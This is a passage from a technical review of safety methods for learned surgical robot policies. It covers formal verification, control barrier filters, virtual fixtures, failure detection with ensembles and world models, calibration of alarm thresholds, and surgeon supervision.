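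The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all eighteen properties for it, with a time limit averaging 20 minutes per property. A surgical network with about 5,000 parameters looks easy to verify by comparison.

But the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The properties for VGG-16 concern small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all of them, so a proof covers only images very close to it. The colonoscopy properties cover every combination of sixteen values across 20% or 60% of their full scale, a much larger region relative to the number of inputs.

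A network's architecture also affects how easily it can be verified. The competition included two small vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with most policies that follow written instructions. They have at most 76,000 parameters, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs caution because the organisers of that test had removed the cases with known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly declared everything safe would therefore also have scored 100%, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

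A better comparison for the surgical policies is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. When researchers first tried to verify its properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Verifying a retraction policy with eight measured inputs should therefore be practical now, at least for properties of single decisions. Proofs covering a wide range of full camera images remain infeasible.

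Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition recorded one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer traced its poor result partly to a late programming error. The organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so two nearly equal scores may swap order when the network runs on a robot. Engineers can guard against this by requiring the safe movement's score to exceed the others by a margin.

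When a proof is not feasible, developers have to rely on tests. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that simulated tests of the whole robot work for a wider range of systems than proofs do, but their conclusions depend on how well the tested conditions represent the real ones.

### Retraining and the FDA's change control plans

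A proof applies to only one set of weights. If a manufacturer retrains the network from the worked example and y₁ changes from x to 1.5x, the two scores now meet at x = 0.6, and the property is false above that point. The old proof is still correct for the original network, but it does not cover the retrained one.

In both Verona studies, closely related networks differed widely in how fully they satisfied the properties, so a proof for an earlier version or a similar network is not good evidence about a new one.

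Engineers can run the verifier again after each update, which requires computing time but no animal tissue. The updated network may fail, and if only one in a hundred passes, the manufacturer may need to train many candidates. Changing the camera may also make the properties outdated. If the new camera produces brighter images, a value of 0.8 no longer means the same distance from the wall, and a network could satisfy the old properties without being safe.

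In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can prepare for updates with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024.

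The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, so the FDA authorises the changes in advance (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, but other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

For a surgical policy, such a plan could limit retraining to new recordings of the same procedure. It could also require every new version to pass the full list of safety properties and a fixed series of trials on artificial tissue before any hospital receives it. The manufacturer would not need to file a new application, but the proof for the old network would not apply to the new one. The plan's value would depend on the properties and trials it requires. If the four colonoscopy properties were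 the only requirement, the plan would allow future policies that steer straight into the wall.

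## Motion limits enforced during an operation

A proof about a trained network no longer holds once the manufacturer retrains it, and proofs covering a wide range of full camera images are not yet feasible. Engineers can instead put a small program, called a safety filter, between the network and the motors. The filter checks every command and changes any unsafe one before it reaches the motors. Only the filter then needs a proof, and retraining the network does not invalidate that proof.

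### The control barrier condition

A filter that waited until the instrument reached a boundary would act too late, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. A control barrier function slows the approach instead. Engineers choose a function h of the instrument's position x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. When the instrument moves with velocity v, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·v, where the gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The filter lets through only velocities that satisfy

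∇h(x)·v ≥ −α·h(x)

The constant α sets how quickly h may shrink. The permitted rate of decrease falls as h does, so h stays on or above the curve h(0)·e^(−αt). That curve approaches zero without reaching it, so an instrument that starts inside the region stays inside.

Suppose the tip moves along a line and has to stay within 10 mm of a centre point. With x in millimetres, engineers can use h = 1 − (x/10)², whose slope is −x/50. For positive x, the condition becomes

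v ≤ α·(100 − x²)/(2x)

With α = 1 per second, it gives these limits:

| Distance from the centre | Highest outward speed |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 24 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 7.5 mm/s |
| 8 mm | 2.25 mm/s |
| 9 mm | 1.06 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 0 |
| 11 mm | −0.95 mm/s |

If the policy commands 5 mm/s outwards, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 5 mm and cuts it to 2.25 mm/s at 8 mm. The negative value at 11 mm means that the filter makes the tip return if something pushes it out of the region.

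In two or three dimensions, many velocities satisfy the condition, and the filter outputs the one closest to the policy's command. For example, if the tip is 8 mm to the right of the centre of a disc-shaped region with a radius of 10 mm, and the policy commands 5 mm/s to the right and 3 mm/s upwards, the filter reduces the rightward speed to 2.25 mm/s and leaves the upward speed unchanged. On the boundary, it removes all outward motion, as the projection in safe experience reshaping does. Engineers can add more boundaries as further conditions, and the filter then finds the closest velocity that satisfies all of them.

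### What the guarantee assumes

The filter depends on a correctly placed boundary and an accurate instrument position. In the example above, if the tracking system reports the tip 1 mm too close to the centre, the filter still allows outward motion at 1.06 mm/s when the tip is already on the boundary, so the tip can end up almost 1 mm outside. To compensate, engineers can shrink the region by the largest tracking error they expect, if they know it.

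The motors then have to carry out the filtered command. In *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for robots that cut out early tumours of the digestive tract. Tendons drive these robots, which makes their motion hard to model, so the filter relies on a separate controller to track the commanded speed. The safety guarantee holds if the tracking error decays exponentially at a rate greater than α, and if the error isn't too large when the robot starts near a boundary. A more permissive filter, with a higher α, therefore needs a faster controller. They tested the filter in simulation, where the robot had to cut around one tumour without entering another beside it.

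Finally, a safe motion has to be available. Stopping is usually safe, because zero velocity satisfies the condition anywhere inside the region, but a robot can't always hold the instrument still. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2026) describes a microsurgical tool that the operator holds like a pen while small actuators move the tip relative to the handle. The software has to predict the hand's next movement, and the limits hold only while the actuators have enough travel left to correct it.

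When the tool doesn't have enough travel for both, the method drops guidance along the intended path before it drops the safety limits. On an artificial task, the method reduced the rate of safety violations by a factor of more than 100 compared with the baselines. Enforcing safety without guidance made the tool about three times less accurate, and adding guidance restored the lost accuracy.

### Virtual fixtures

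Surgeons were using software boundaries, called virtual fixtures, long before learned policies controlled surgical robots. Some virtual fixtures keep an instrument out of a forbidden region. In knee replacement, for example, Mako's robot restricts the surgeon to the outline of the planned prosthesis. Others guide the instrument, such as the virtual drill guide described in *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025), which keeps the drill on a planned axis while the surgeon controls the depth.

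Motion boundaries can follow anatomy in detail. In *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020) built a boundary from a surface of nearly a million triangles and still updated the limits 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments with a tool designed for the dVRK, the boundary helped operators follow the cutting path and control the depth more accurately.

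Many virtual fixtures only resist the operator's movements at the controls. In *Toward a framework integrating augmented reality and virtual fixtures* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), ten people used a da Vinci robot to remove imitation lymph nodes from around a blood vessel. Resistance reduced collisions with the vessel by 21% with one way of computing the force and by 48% with another. This resistance helps only an operator who can feel it, so a fixture for a learned policy has to change the policy's commands.

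In their endoscopy study, Kim and colleagues write that virtual fixtures usually switch on abruptly, which can cause sudden movements that damage tissue, and that they lack formal safety guarantees. The second criticism is too broad, since researchers proved one such algorithm safe in 2013.

### An error that a proof exposed

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) examines a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. A sensor measures how hard the surgeon pushes, and the robot moves the tool at a speed proportional to that force. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the working area with flat boundaries. The tool slows down within a distance D of a boundary and should stop when it reaches the boundary.

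An early version slowed the tool in every direction, even when the surgeon was pulling it away from the boundary. The designers replaced it with a rule that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the boundary:

v′ = v − (1 − d/D)·(v·n)·n

Here d is the tool's distance from the boundary, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. If there are several boundaries, the software applies the rule to each in turn.

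Kouskoulas and colleagues tried to prove this design safe, using theorem-proving software for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. The attempt exposed two faults. The first was that the robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. A tool moving at 100 mm/s travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a slow zone 1 mm thick before the software reacted.

The second fault appears where boundaries meet at an acute angle. Suppose two boundaries meet at 60° and the tool slides along the first towards the corner at 4 mm/s. In the corner, the rule removes the part of the velocity perpendicular to the second boundary. The remaining movement takes the tool through the first boundary at 1.7 mm/s, because the software has already processed that boundary and does not check it again. A filter that solved for both boundaries at once would have stopped the tool.

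The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but didn't know whether it mattered in practice. Tests with one boundary at a time would not have revealed the irregularity, because a version corrected for the delay was provably safe with a single boundary. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) gives a simplified proof of that kind.

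The redesigned algorithm predicts the tool's path until the next response. If the path would cross a boundary, the algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 that is small enough to prevent the crossing. Another boundary can only make the factor smaller, so it can't undo the protection of the first. The drawback is that sideways movement slows along with movement toward the boundary.

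Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new algorithm safe for any number of flat boundaries at any angle. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. It covers the algorithm's design but not the code that implements it, and it assumes that the tool starts inside the boundaries. The proof allows any force that changes at a steady rate within each control step, so it would also hold if a neural network supplied the force instead of a surgeon's hand.

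### Filters around learned policies

Hu and colleagues put a barrier-function filter around several surgical policies. One came from reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations, and another from imitation learning. In simulation, they placed a forbidden cylinder or sphere in the workspace and ran each combination of policy, task and shape 60 times. With the cylinder, they found:

| Task | Policy | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task completed without collision, filter |
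|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| | Imitation learning | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Retrieve gauze | Reinforcement learning | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| | Imitation learning | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Pick up a needle | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | Imitation learning | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Move a block between pegs | Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0% | 65% |
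| | Imitation learning | 100% | 10% | 65% |

The reinforcement-learning policy had no collisions with the sphere either, so all 480 filtered trials were free of such collisions. The filter added less than 4 milliseconds of computing time.

Hu and colleagues present a theorem that the filter keeps the robot safe under certain assumptions. Some collisions remained when the imitation policy ran with the filter, so at least one of those assumptions failed. It may have been the assumed limit on the error in the learned model of the robot's motion. The researchers set this limit to the largest error they had measured, but later errors could be larger.

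The researchers then ran the reinforcement-learning policy on a physical dVRK, with a forbidden zone between the instrument and the object it had to pick up. The instrument entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. This is good evidence that the filter works on real hardware, although ten trials without an entry are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The zones were spheres and cylinders 68 to 80 mm across, which the researchers had entered by hand. The filter checked only the position of the instrument's working end, so the shaft could still have passed through the zone.

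In another test, a conventional path-following controller cut along a planned line on an artificial lung. The filter made it detour around a sphere representing blood vessels and then rejoin the line.

Researchers in Milan, who had developed safe experience reshaping, used reinforcement learning to train a policy for removing lymph nodes, with virtual fixtures that limit the motion of the whole arm. They then transferred the policy to a real robot, where a vision module finds the structures that need protection and builds the fixtures around them. The method broke the limits less often and completed the task more often than the alternatives.

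Keyhole surgery adds another limit because the instrument has to pivot where it enters the body. *Actuation and Control of Passive Tendon-Driven Soft Extensions Through Rigid Manipulator Motion* (2026) expresses this limit as three barrier functions, for the width of the opening, the cone of permitted angles and the depth of insertion. The experiments used an industrial arm with a soft extension, and some included an obstacle as well as these limits.

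### Rules about what happens over time

A barrier function judges one moment at a time, but some mistakes become visible only over several seconds, such as stitching in the wrong direction. Run-time verification checks the record of an operation, while the operation is going on, against rules written in a formal language. Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, proposed this in 2024 for robotic removal of the oesophagus. Their system would warn the surgeon without blocking any movement. One of their rules is

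□(distance > d)

The sign □ means "at every moment", so the instrument must always stay more than d away from the aorta. Other rules cover tools that leave the camera's view, pauses that last too long, and hesitant movement, defined as a speed that rises above a threshold, drops below it and rises again.

Only a small part of this system had been built. It couldn't check the rule about the aorta because it had no reliable way to recognise anatomy in live images. The preliminary work used motion data from a person making two stitches with a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), and it gives no figures for correct or false warnings.

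The rule about the aorta also needs a value for d. A warning at zero distance comes too late, but a warning at 1 cm would often be wrong, because surgeons sometimes have to work closer than that. Gogoladze and colleagues suggest that the right distance depends on the phase of the operation and on the tool's speed and direction. A barrier condition already accounts for speed and direction, since it allows an instrument close to the boundary if the instrument moves slowly or parallel to the boundary.

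### When the tissue moves

If the boundary moves, standing still may no longer be safe. Let d be the distance between the tip and a vessel, and u the speed at which the vessel approaches. The highest permitted speed towards the vessel is then

v ≤ α·d − u

With α = 1 per second, if a vessel 2 mm away approaches at 3 mm/s, the limit is −1 mm/s, so the instrument has to retreat at 1 mm/s or faster. If the gripper is holding tissue at that moment, retreating could tear it, and the robot has no safe movement.

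A boundary taken from a scan goes out of date as soon as the robot pulls on the tissue, so software has to keep re-estimating it. In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robotic Surgery* (Nia Kosari, 2013), a depth camera measures the scene in real time and the software places a fixture around the protected areas it finds. But the camera measures only visible surfaces, so it can't locate a vessel under fat. Measurements also arrive late. If they are 0.2 seconds old, a vessel moving at 3 mm/s is 0.6 mm from its recorded position, and the safety margin has to cover that distance.

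Regular motion is easier to handle because software can predict it. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a project report from Aalborg University, describes virtual-fixture control for a beating heart and barrier functions that keep the tool out of unsafe areas. The controllers run on a first-generation da Vinci. Software can't predict bleeding or a slipping grasp in the same way.

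A safety proof can allow for some changes to a boundary. Kouskoulas and colleagues note that their algorithm stays safe if the software removes a boundary at any time, or adds one at the start of a control step while the tool is on the safe side of it. If a new estimate shows that the tool is already inside the vessel's safety margin, the proof no longer applies.

### The cost of caution

A lower α keeps the instrument further from danger but slows its work near the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, moving from 8 mm to 9.5 mm takes at least 1.3 seconds with α = 1 per second and 6.5 seconds with α = 0.2. When Hu and colleagues raised the corresponding constant from 5 to 25, the average safety margin in a simulated path-following task fell from 99 mm to 48 mm. They warn that a high value can leave the robot too little room to compensate for delays and model errors, while a low value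 can stop it from completing its task.

A filter can also bring the robot to a permanent halt. If the target lies directly behind a round vessel, the policy may command a movement straight ahead. The filter removes that movement, and because the command has no sideways component, the instrument stops in front of the vessel. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in numerical examples, where many paths ended on the edge of an obstacle. Adjusting the controller and the filter together let the paths reach the target without entering the obstacle. However, engineers then lose some of the convenience of adding a filter to any finished policy.

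Some systems switch to a separate safe controller instead of adjusting the command. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes verified fallback controllers for aircraft and other vehicles, and warns that the main and fallback controllers can interfere with each other and block progress. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives an example from a robot that handles a bag using camera images. A filter that switched between the robot's imitation policy and a safe controller prevented spilling but stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

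The needle-picking results show how far task success can fall in a surgical task. Without a forbidden zone, Hu and colleagues' imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of simulated trials. With the cylinder and the filter, it succeeded safely in 12%, collided in 5%, and neither hit the zone nor finished in the remaining 83%. The reinforcement-learning policy's success rate fell only from 94% to 87%. The detour probably took the imitation policy to positions its demonstrations didn't cover, from which it hadn't learned to reach the needle. A barrier function doesn't measure whether a policy can do the task from its current position, and *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) pairs one with uncertainty estimates.

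## Detecting unfamiliar situations

A basic policy returns a movement even for an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. Some researchers therefore add a detector that estimates how reliable the policy's output is. When the estimated reliability is low, the robot can stop, plan again or hand control to the surgeon.

### Lack of data and noise

A policy's output can have two kinds of uncertainty, and only the epistemic kind shows that a situation is unfamiliar. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks when the policy trains on more examples of the situation. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from variety in the task, such as two equally good routes around an obstacle, and more examples don't remove it.

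*SEVI* (2026) tested this using reinforcement learning on a physical robot that plugs in a USB connector. The researchers trained a safety estimator on 10%, 50% or all of 200 recorded attempts from a region where the task tended to fail. On 50 new attempts, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the amount of training data increased.

A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random initial weights. Where training data are plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards the same answer. Where there are none, the networks can give different answers. If network i predicts a movement with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the whole ensemble is

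total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term measures noise and the second measures disagreement. If four networks output sideways tip movements of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 mm, the disagreement is 0.005 mm². If they output −2, 0, 1 and 3 mm, it is 3.25 mm².

Disagreement caused by an unfamiliar situation is harder to distinguish from random variation when policies generate movements partly at random. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle 5 mm to the left and half pass it 5 mm to the right. Two identical, well-trained networks may then propose movements 10 mm apart, although the situation is familiar to both. Engineers would have to sample each network many times to find out that both allow either route.

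### An ensemble for simulated suturing

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues used an ensemble to detect unfamiliar situations while a simulated da Vinci arm pushed a needle into an artificial suturing pad. They trained four diffusion policies, networks that start with random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. The policies learned by imitating about 100 demonstrations, which a program produced using the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. The policies never received these positions.

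Each network takes camera images and the arm's position and proposes a sequence of eight movements. The robot carries out the first four movements of the networks' average sequence. Averaging is risky when there are two good routes around an obstacle, because the average of a left and a right detour leads straight into it.

The detector takes the largest value in the covariance of the proposed movements, a measure of how much they differ. It compares this value with a normal distribution fitted to values from familiar situations, using a likelihood-ratio test at a significance level of 0.05. In the simplest form of this test, the ratio is

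λ = e^(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the new value and the familiar average. The detector raises an alarm when λ falls below 0.15, which corresponds to a z of about 2. Empleo and colleagues also multiply the standard deviation by an adjustable factor, so the true false-alarm rate may differ from 5%.

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | In the run shown, dropped at step 8 and flagged at step 30 |
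| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Flagged throughout |
| Pad moved before insertion | 9 | Uncertainty did not always rise |
| Pad moved after insertion | 27 | Flagged at around step 70 |

Detecting the dropped needle took 22 steps, probably because the gripper and the pad had hidden most of it, so the image changed little when it fell. Moving the pad before insertion often produced images like those from other starting positions in the training data. The policy followed the pad, and no alarm was needed. Moving the pad after insertion created a state that was not in any demonstration.

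These results show that disagreement rises in some unfamiliar situations, but they don't include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. At each step, the detector also used the highest uncertainty across all runs of an experiment, whereas an operation has only one run. If the threshold was set for single runs with a 5% false-alarm rate, the highest of twelve normal values would exceed it 46% of the time, and the highest of 27 would exceed it 75% of the time. The alarms appeared on a graph but did not stop the robot, so the experiments did not test a handover to a surgeon.

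Empleo and colleagues added a barrier function to stop the needle from tearing the tissue if the detector failed. The function keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid centred between the entry and exit points of the stitch. The simulator could not run the necessary speed controller faster than once per second, so they recorded a path and applied the barrier function to it afterwards. A physical da Vinci Research Kit accepts at least 100 commands per second. The original path would have left the ellipsoid, but the corrected path stayed inside it. This confirms that the calculation works on that path, but an offline test can't reproduce live use, where each correction would also change the next camera image and therefore the policy's next movement.

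The study's policies learned by imitation, and it reports no violation rate, but Shahid and colleagues list it under safety-constrained reinforcement learning and credit it with "near-zero violations" in unfamiliar conditions. The study's journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), also evaluates the system in a simulator.

### False alarms over a whole run

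A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to each step. If a run has 70 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁷⁰ = 97%

Almost every normal run would therefore be interrupted. To interrupt only 5% of normal runs, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.07%. Engineers would then need a lot of data to accurately estimate the uncertainty values that occur in only one normal step in 1,400.

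Alternatively, the detector can require three consecutive alarms, which delays detection by two steps. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, the chance of a false detection in 70 independent steps is then about 0.8%, compared with 97% when a single alarm is enough. In practice neighbouring steps resemble each other, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by another. The 0.8% is therefore too low and the 97% too high.

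*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths its scores by averaging them over 50 samples, with the most recent weighted most heavily, so a single odd camera frame has little effect.

### Calibration on whole runs

Conformal calibration avoids the problem of adding up steps by setting the threshold from whole runs. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 19 successful runs of a policy on each task, recorded the highest score in each run, and used the highest of those 19 values as the threshold.

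If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the twenty runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1 in 20, however many steps it has and however strongly they depend on each other. In general, with N calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

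when the peaks are sorted from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. A 1% rate requires at least 99 successful runs, which is a lot of animal tissue.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the researchers might have collected. A set that happens to have low peaks gives a threshold that is too strict, and for about one set in seven, the false-alarm rate exceeds 10%.

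The guarantee also fails if conditions change. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the guarantee requires calibration and test runs to come from the same distribution, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour as reasons this requirement may not hold. In surgery, a new patient could be another reason. Calibration on successful runs also does not limit the number of missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would produce no false alarms but miss every failure.

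A constant threshold may also suit one part of a task better than another. In suturing, movements can vary widely as the needle approaches the tissue but have to converge at the entry point. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) lets the threshold change during a run, based on how far normal runs stray from their average course. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar method, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but the share of failures detected also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%.

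### Predicting failure on animal tissue

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble on a physical robot that pulls a piece of tissue into a desired shape. They trained five networks to predict which movement leads from one shape to another, using about 11,600 simulated examples of a soft box being pulled. The training uses random movements and no reward, so it is neither imitation of an expert nor reinforcement learning.

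The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on chicken muscle with a good grasping point and an easy target shape. It succeeded in only one of 15 trials with poor grasping points, unusual tissue shapes or targets that required several different movements, such as folding.

The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly, but its change after the first movement predicted it well. Disagreement tended to fall more in successful trials, as the tissue began to approach its target. Thompson and colleagues therefore raised an alarm if disagreement had not fallen far enough after the first movement. They set the thresholds on chicken and tested them in 20 further trials on chicken and 20 on beef. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of these 40 trials.

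| Disagreement measured | Failures predicted (of 21) | False alarms (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Alarm if either exceeds its threshold | 20 | 9 |

The thresholds worked at least as well on beef as on chicken, which is encouraging because they were set without using beef. In a two-handed task, however, the position threshold triggered requests for help in seven of ten trials when only one needed it. The rotation threshold, which was less accurate in the main experiment, made no errors in this task.

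Thompson and colleagues report that the detector raised success from 47.5% to 95%, but the higher figure counts trials that a person finished by remote control. With the position threshold, the robot completed 15 of the 40 trials alone and a person completed 23. Without a detector, the robot would have completed 19 alone, so the detector prevented failures by requesting human help and made the robot slightly less autonomous. It checks only the first change in disagreement, so it can't detect tissue that slips out of the gripper later.

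### Errors that every network shares

For comparison, Huang and colleagues built a similar detector that used the change in disagreement among three imitation policies. It detected only 32% of failures, partly because many of them happened during the task and did not make the policies disagree. For example, the detector missed all ten failures in which the camera froze, because the old image still showed a familiar, normal scene.

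Disagreement can also stay low when the scene is clearly unfamiliar. When Huang and colleagues added simulated blood to the images during needle pickup, the ensemble detected none of the 20 failures. All its networks had learned from the same demonstrations and used the same fixed image-processing network, so they may have made similar errors on the altered images. For example, four networks that propose advancing by 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 mm barely disagree, but all are wrong if the right movement is to stop.

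Research outside surgery has found the same weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that when networks used in place of engineering simulations are closely correlated, they give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks made very similar predictions and still agreed on data that differed from their training data, where their errors grew.

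Making the networks in an ensemble larger may not help it detect unfamiliar situations. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes experiments in which each member of an ensemble was an average of several networks. The more networks each member contained, the less the members disagreed and the worse they became at recognising unfamiliar images. Similar patterns appeared in single networks with very wide layers. Developers therefore have to test whether their networks disagree in the situations that matter, including ones with blood or smoke.

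### Checking the scene instead of the policy

Huang and colleagues' main detector checks how the scene responds to the robot's movements. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera should show next. The model receives four recent compressed images and the next four commanded movements, and learns from successful demonstrations which images can follow.

The model generates a possible image by gradually transforming random noise. To score a real image, the detector runs this process backwards and finds the noise that would have produced it. The score is

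r = |ε/σ|²

where ε is the recovered noise and σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. A high score means that the image was an unlikely result of the movements. If the robot lifts its gripper and the tissue stays behind, each image may look normal, but the sequence does not.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on imitation policies for four tasks. They simulated picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. For retracting artificial tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube), they used a physical da Vinci Research Kit. The tests included 320 failed runs, most of them caused deliberately, and 80 successful ones.

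| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model, camera on the instrument | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Same, without the commanded movements | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| World model, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Unusual single images, camera on the instrument | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, camera on the instrument | 17.8% | 16.2% |

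The detector depends heavily on a close view. With the fixed camera, it missed more than half the failures, including all 20 insecure grasps of the needle. With the close view, it detected 99% of the failures the researchers caused but only 88% of those the policies produced on their own, so its detection rate in ordinary use may be nearer 88%. The best model was also slightly better than the average over four training runs with different random seeds, which was 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms.

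The detector raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. On the physical robot, the delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for a lost grasp on the tissue to 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels almost 10 mm during the average delay, so a detector can't replace a motion limit near a vessel. The average excludes failures that the detector missed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve a short delay by raising very few alarms, or by raising one immediately in every run.

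Alarms are less useful when the policy rarely fails. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, a detector with 95.6% detection and 2.5% false alarms gives about 26 false alarms for each correct one. Thompson and colleagues' position threshold would give over 230. In both studies, at least half of the test runs were failures, so most alarms were correct.

### Stopping at novelty or generalising to it

Developers want a policy to work on new patients, but a detector that stops it whenever anything is new would prevent that. Thompson and colleagues trained their networks only on simulated boxes, yet the networks succeeded in every easy trial on chicken. A strict novelty test would have stopped all of those trials because the training included no real tissue.

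Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained an imitation policy on demonstrations from four rabbits and tested it on four new, live rabbits. It removed the appendix in three of them while a surgeon selected each phase of the operation. An alarm that went off for every new animal would have prevented all three successes. However, the surgeon had to select the phases because the network meant to recognise them stopped working with the unfamiliar endoscope used in those operations.

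Hu and colleagues keep the instrument near demonstrated positions, which avoids some unfamiliar situations but does not account for the tissue. An instrument in a familiar position could be above an artery that was not present in any demonstration.

The robot can also respond to uncertainty by taking new images and planning again. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an imitation policy that plans a sequence of movements from images and a written instruction. The method generates each plan twice, with slightly different random numbers, and the robot follows it only up to the point where the two versions diverge before replanning. Success rose from 55% to 80% on artificial tissue and from 55% to 60% with needles. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the needle improvement is only one more success,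 and even the tissue improvement could be due to chance. The method doesn't separate lack of data from noise, but this matters less when the robot responds only by making a new plan.

An alarm can also depend on how dangerous a situation is. *SEVI* reports that the robot in the USB experiments balanced safety and performance best when it used both the predicted risk and the uncertainty of that prediction. A surgical robot could then continue in an unfamiliar but harmless situation, such as moving through empty space, and stop beside an artery even when the uncertainty is small. This works only if the risk estimate is reliable in new situations.

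The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms do. Thompson and colleagues add the number of missed failures to the number of false alarms multiplied by q, the probability that an unnecessary interruption causes a failure elsewhere, for instance by distracting a surgeon from another patient. In their 40 trials, the total is 2 + 4q for the position threshold and 1 + 9q for the combined alarm. The combined alarm is therefore better only if fewer than one in five false alarms causes a failure elsewhere.

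## The surgeon as supervisor and fallback

A detector that hands control to the surgeon is useful only if the surgeon can take over in time. People can also step in earlier, by stopping bad attempts during training or by approving a plan before the robot moves. They have more time to think when they step in early, but they know less about what the robot will eventually do.

### Supervising the training

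Most surgical policies train in simulators, where a bad movement harms nobody. On physical hardware, a person can watch each attempt and stop the arm before it damages something. In *Towards Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Surgical Robots*, Ou and Tavakoli (2023) proposed combining this kind of real-time human supervision with demonstrations.

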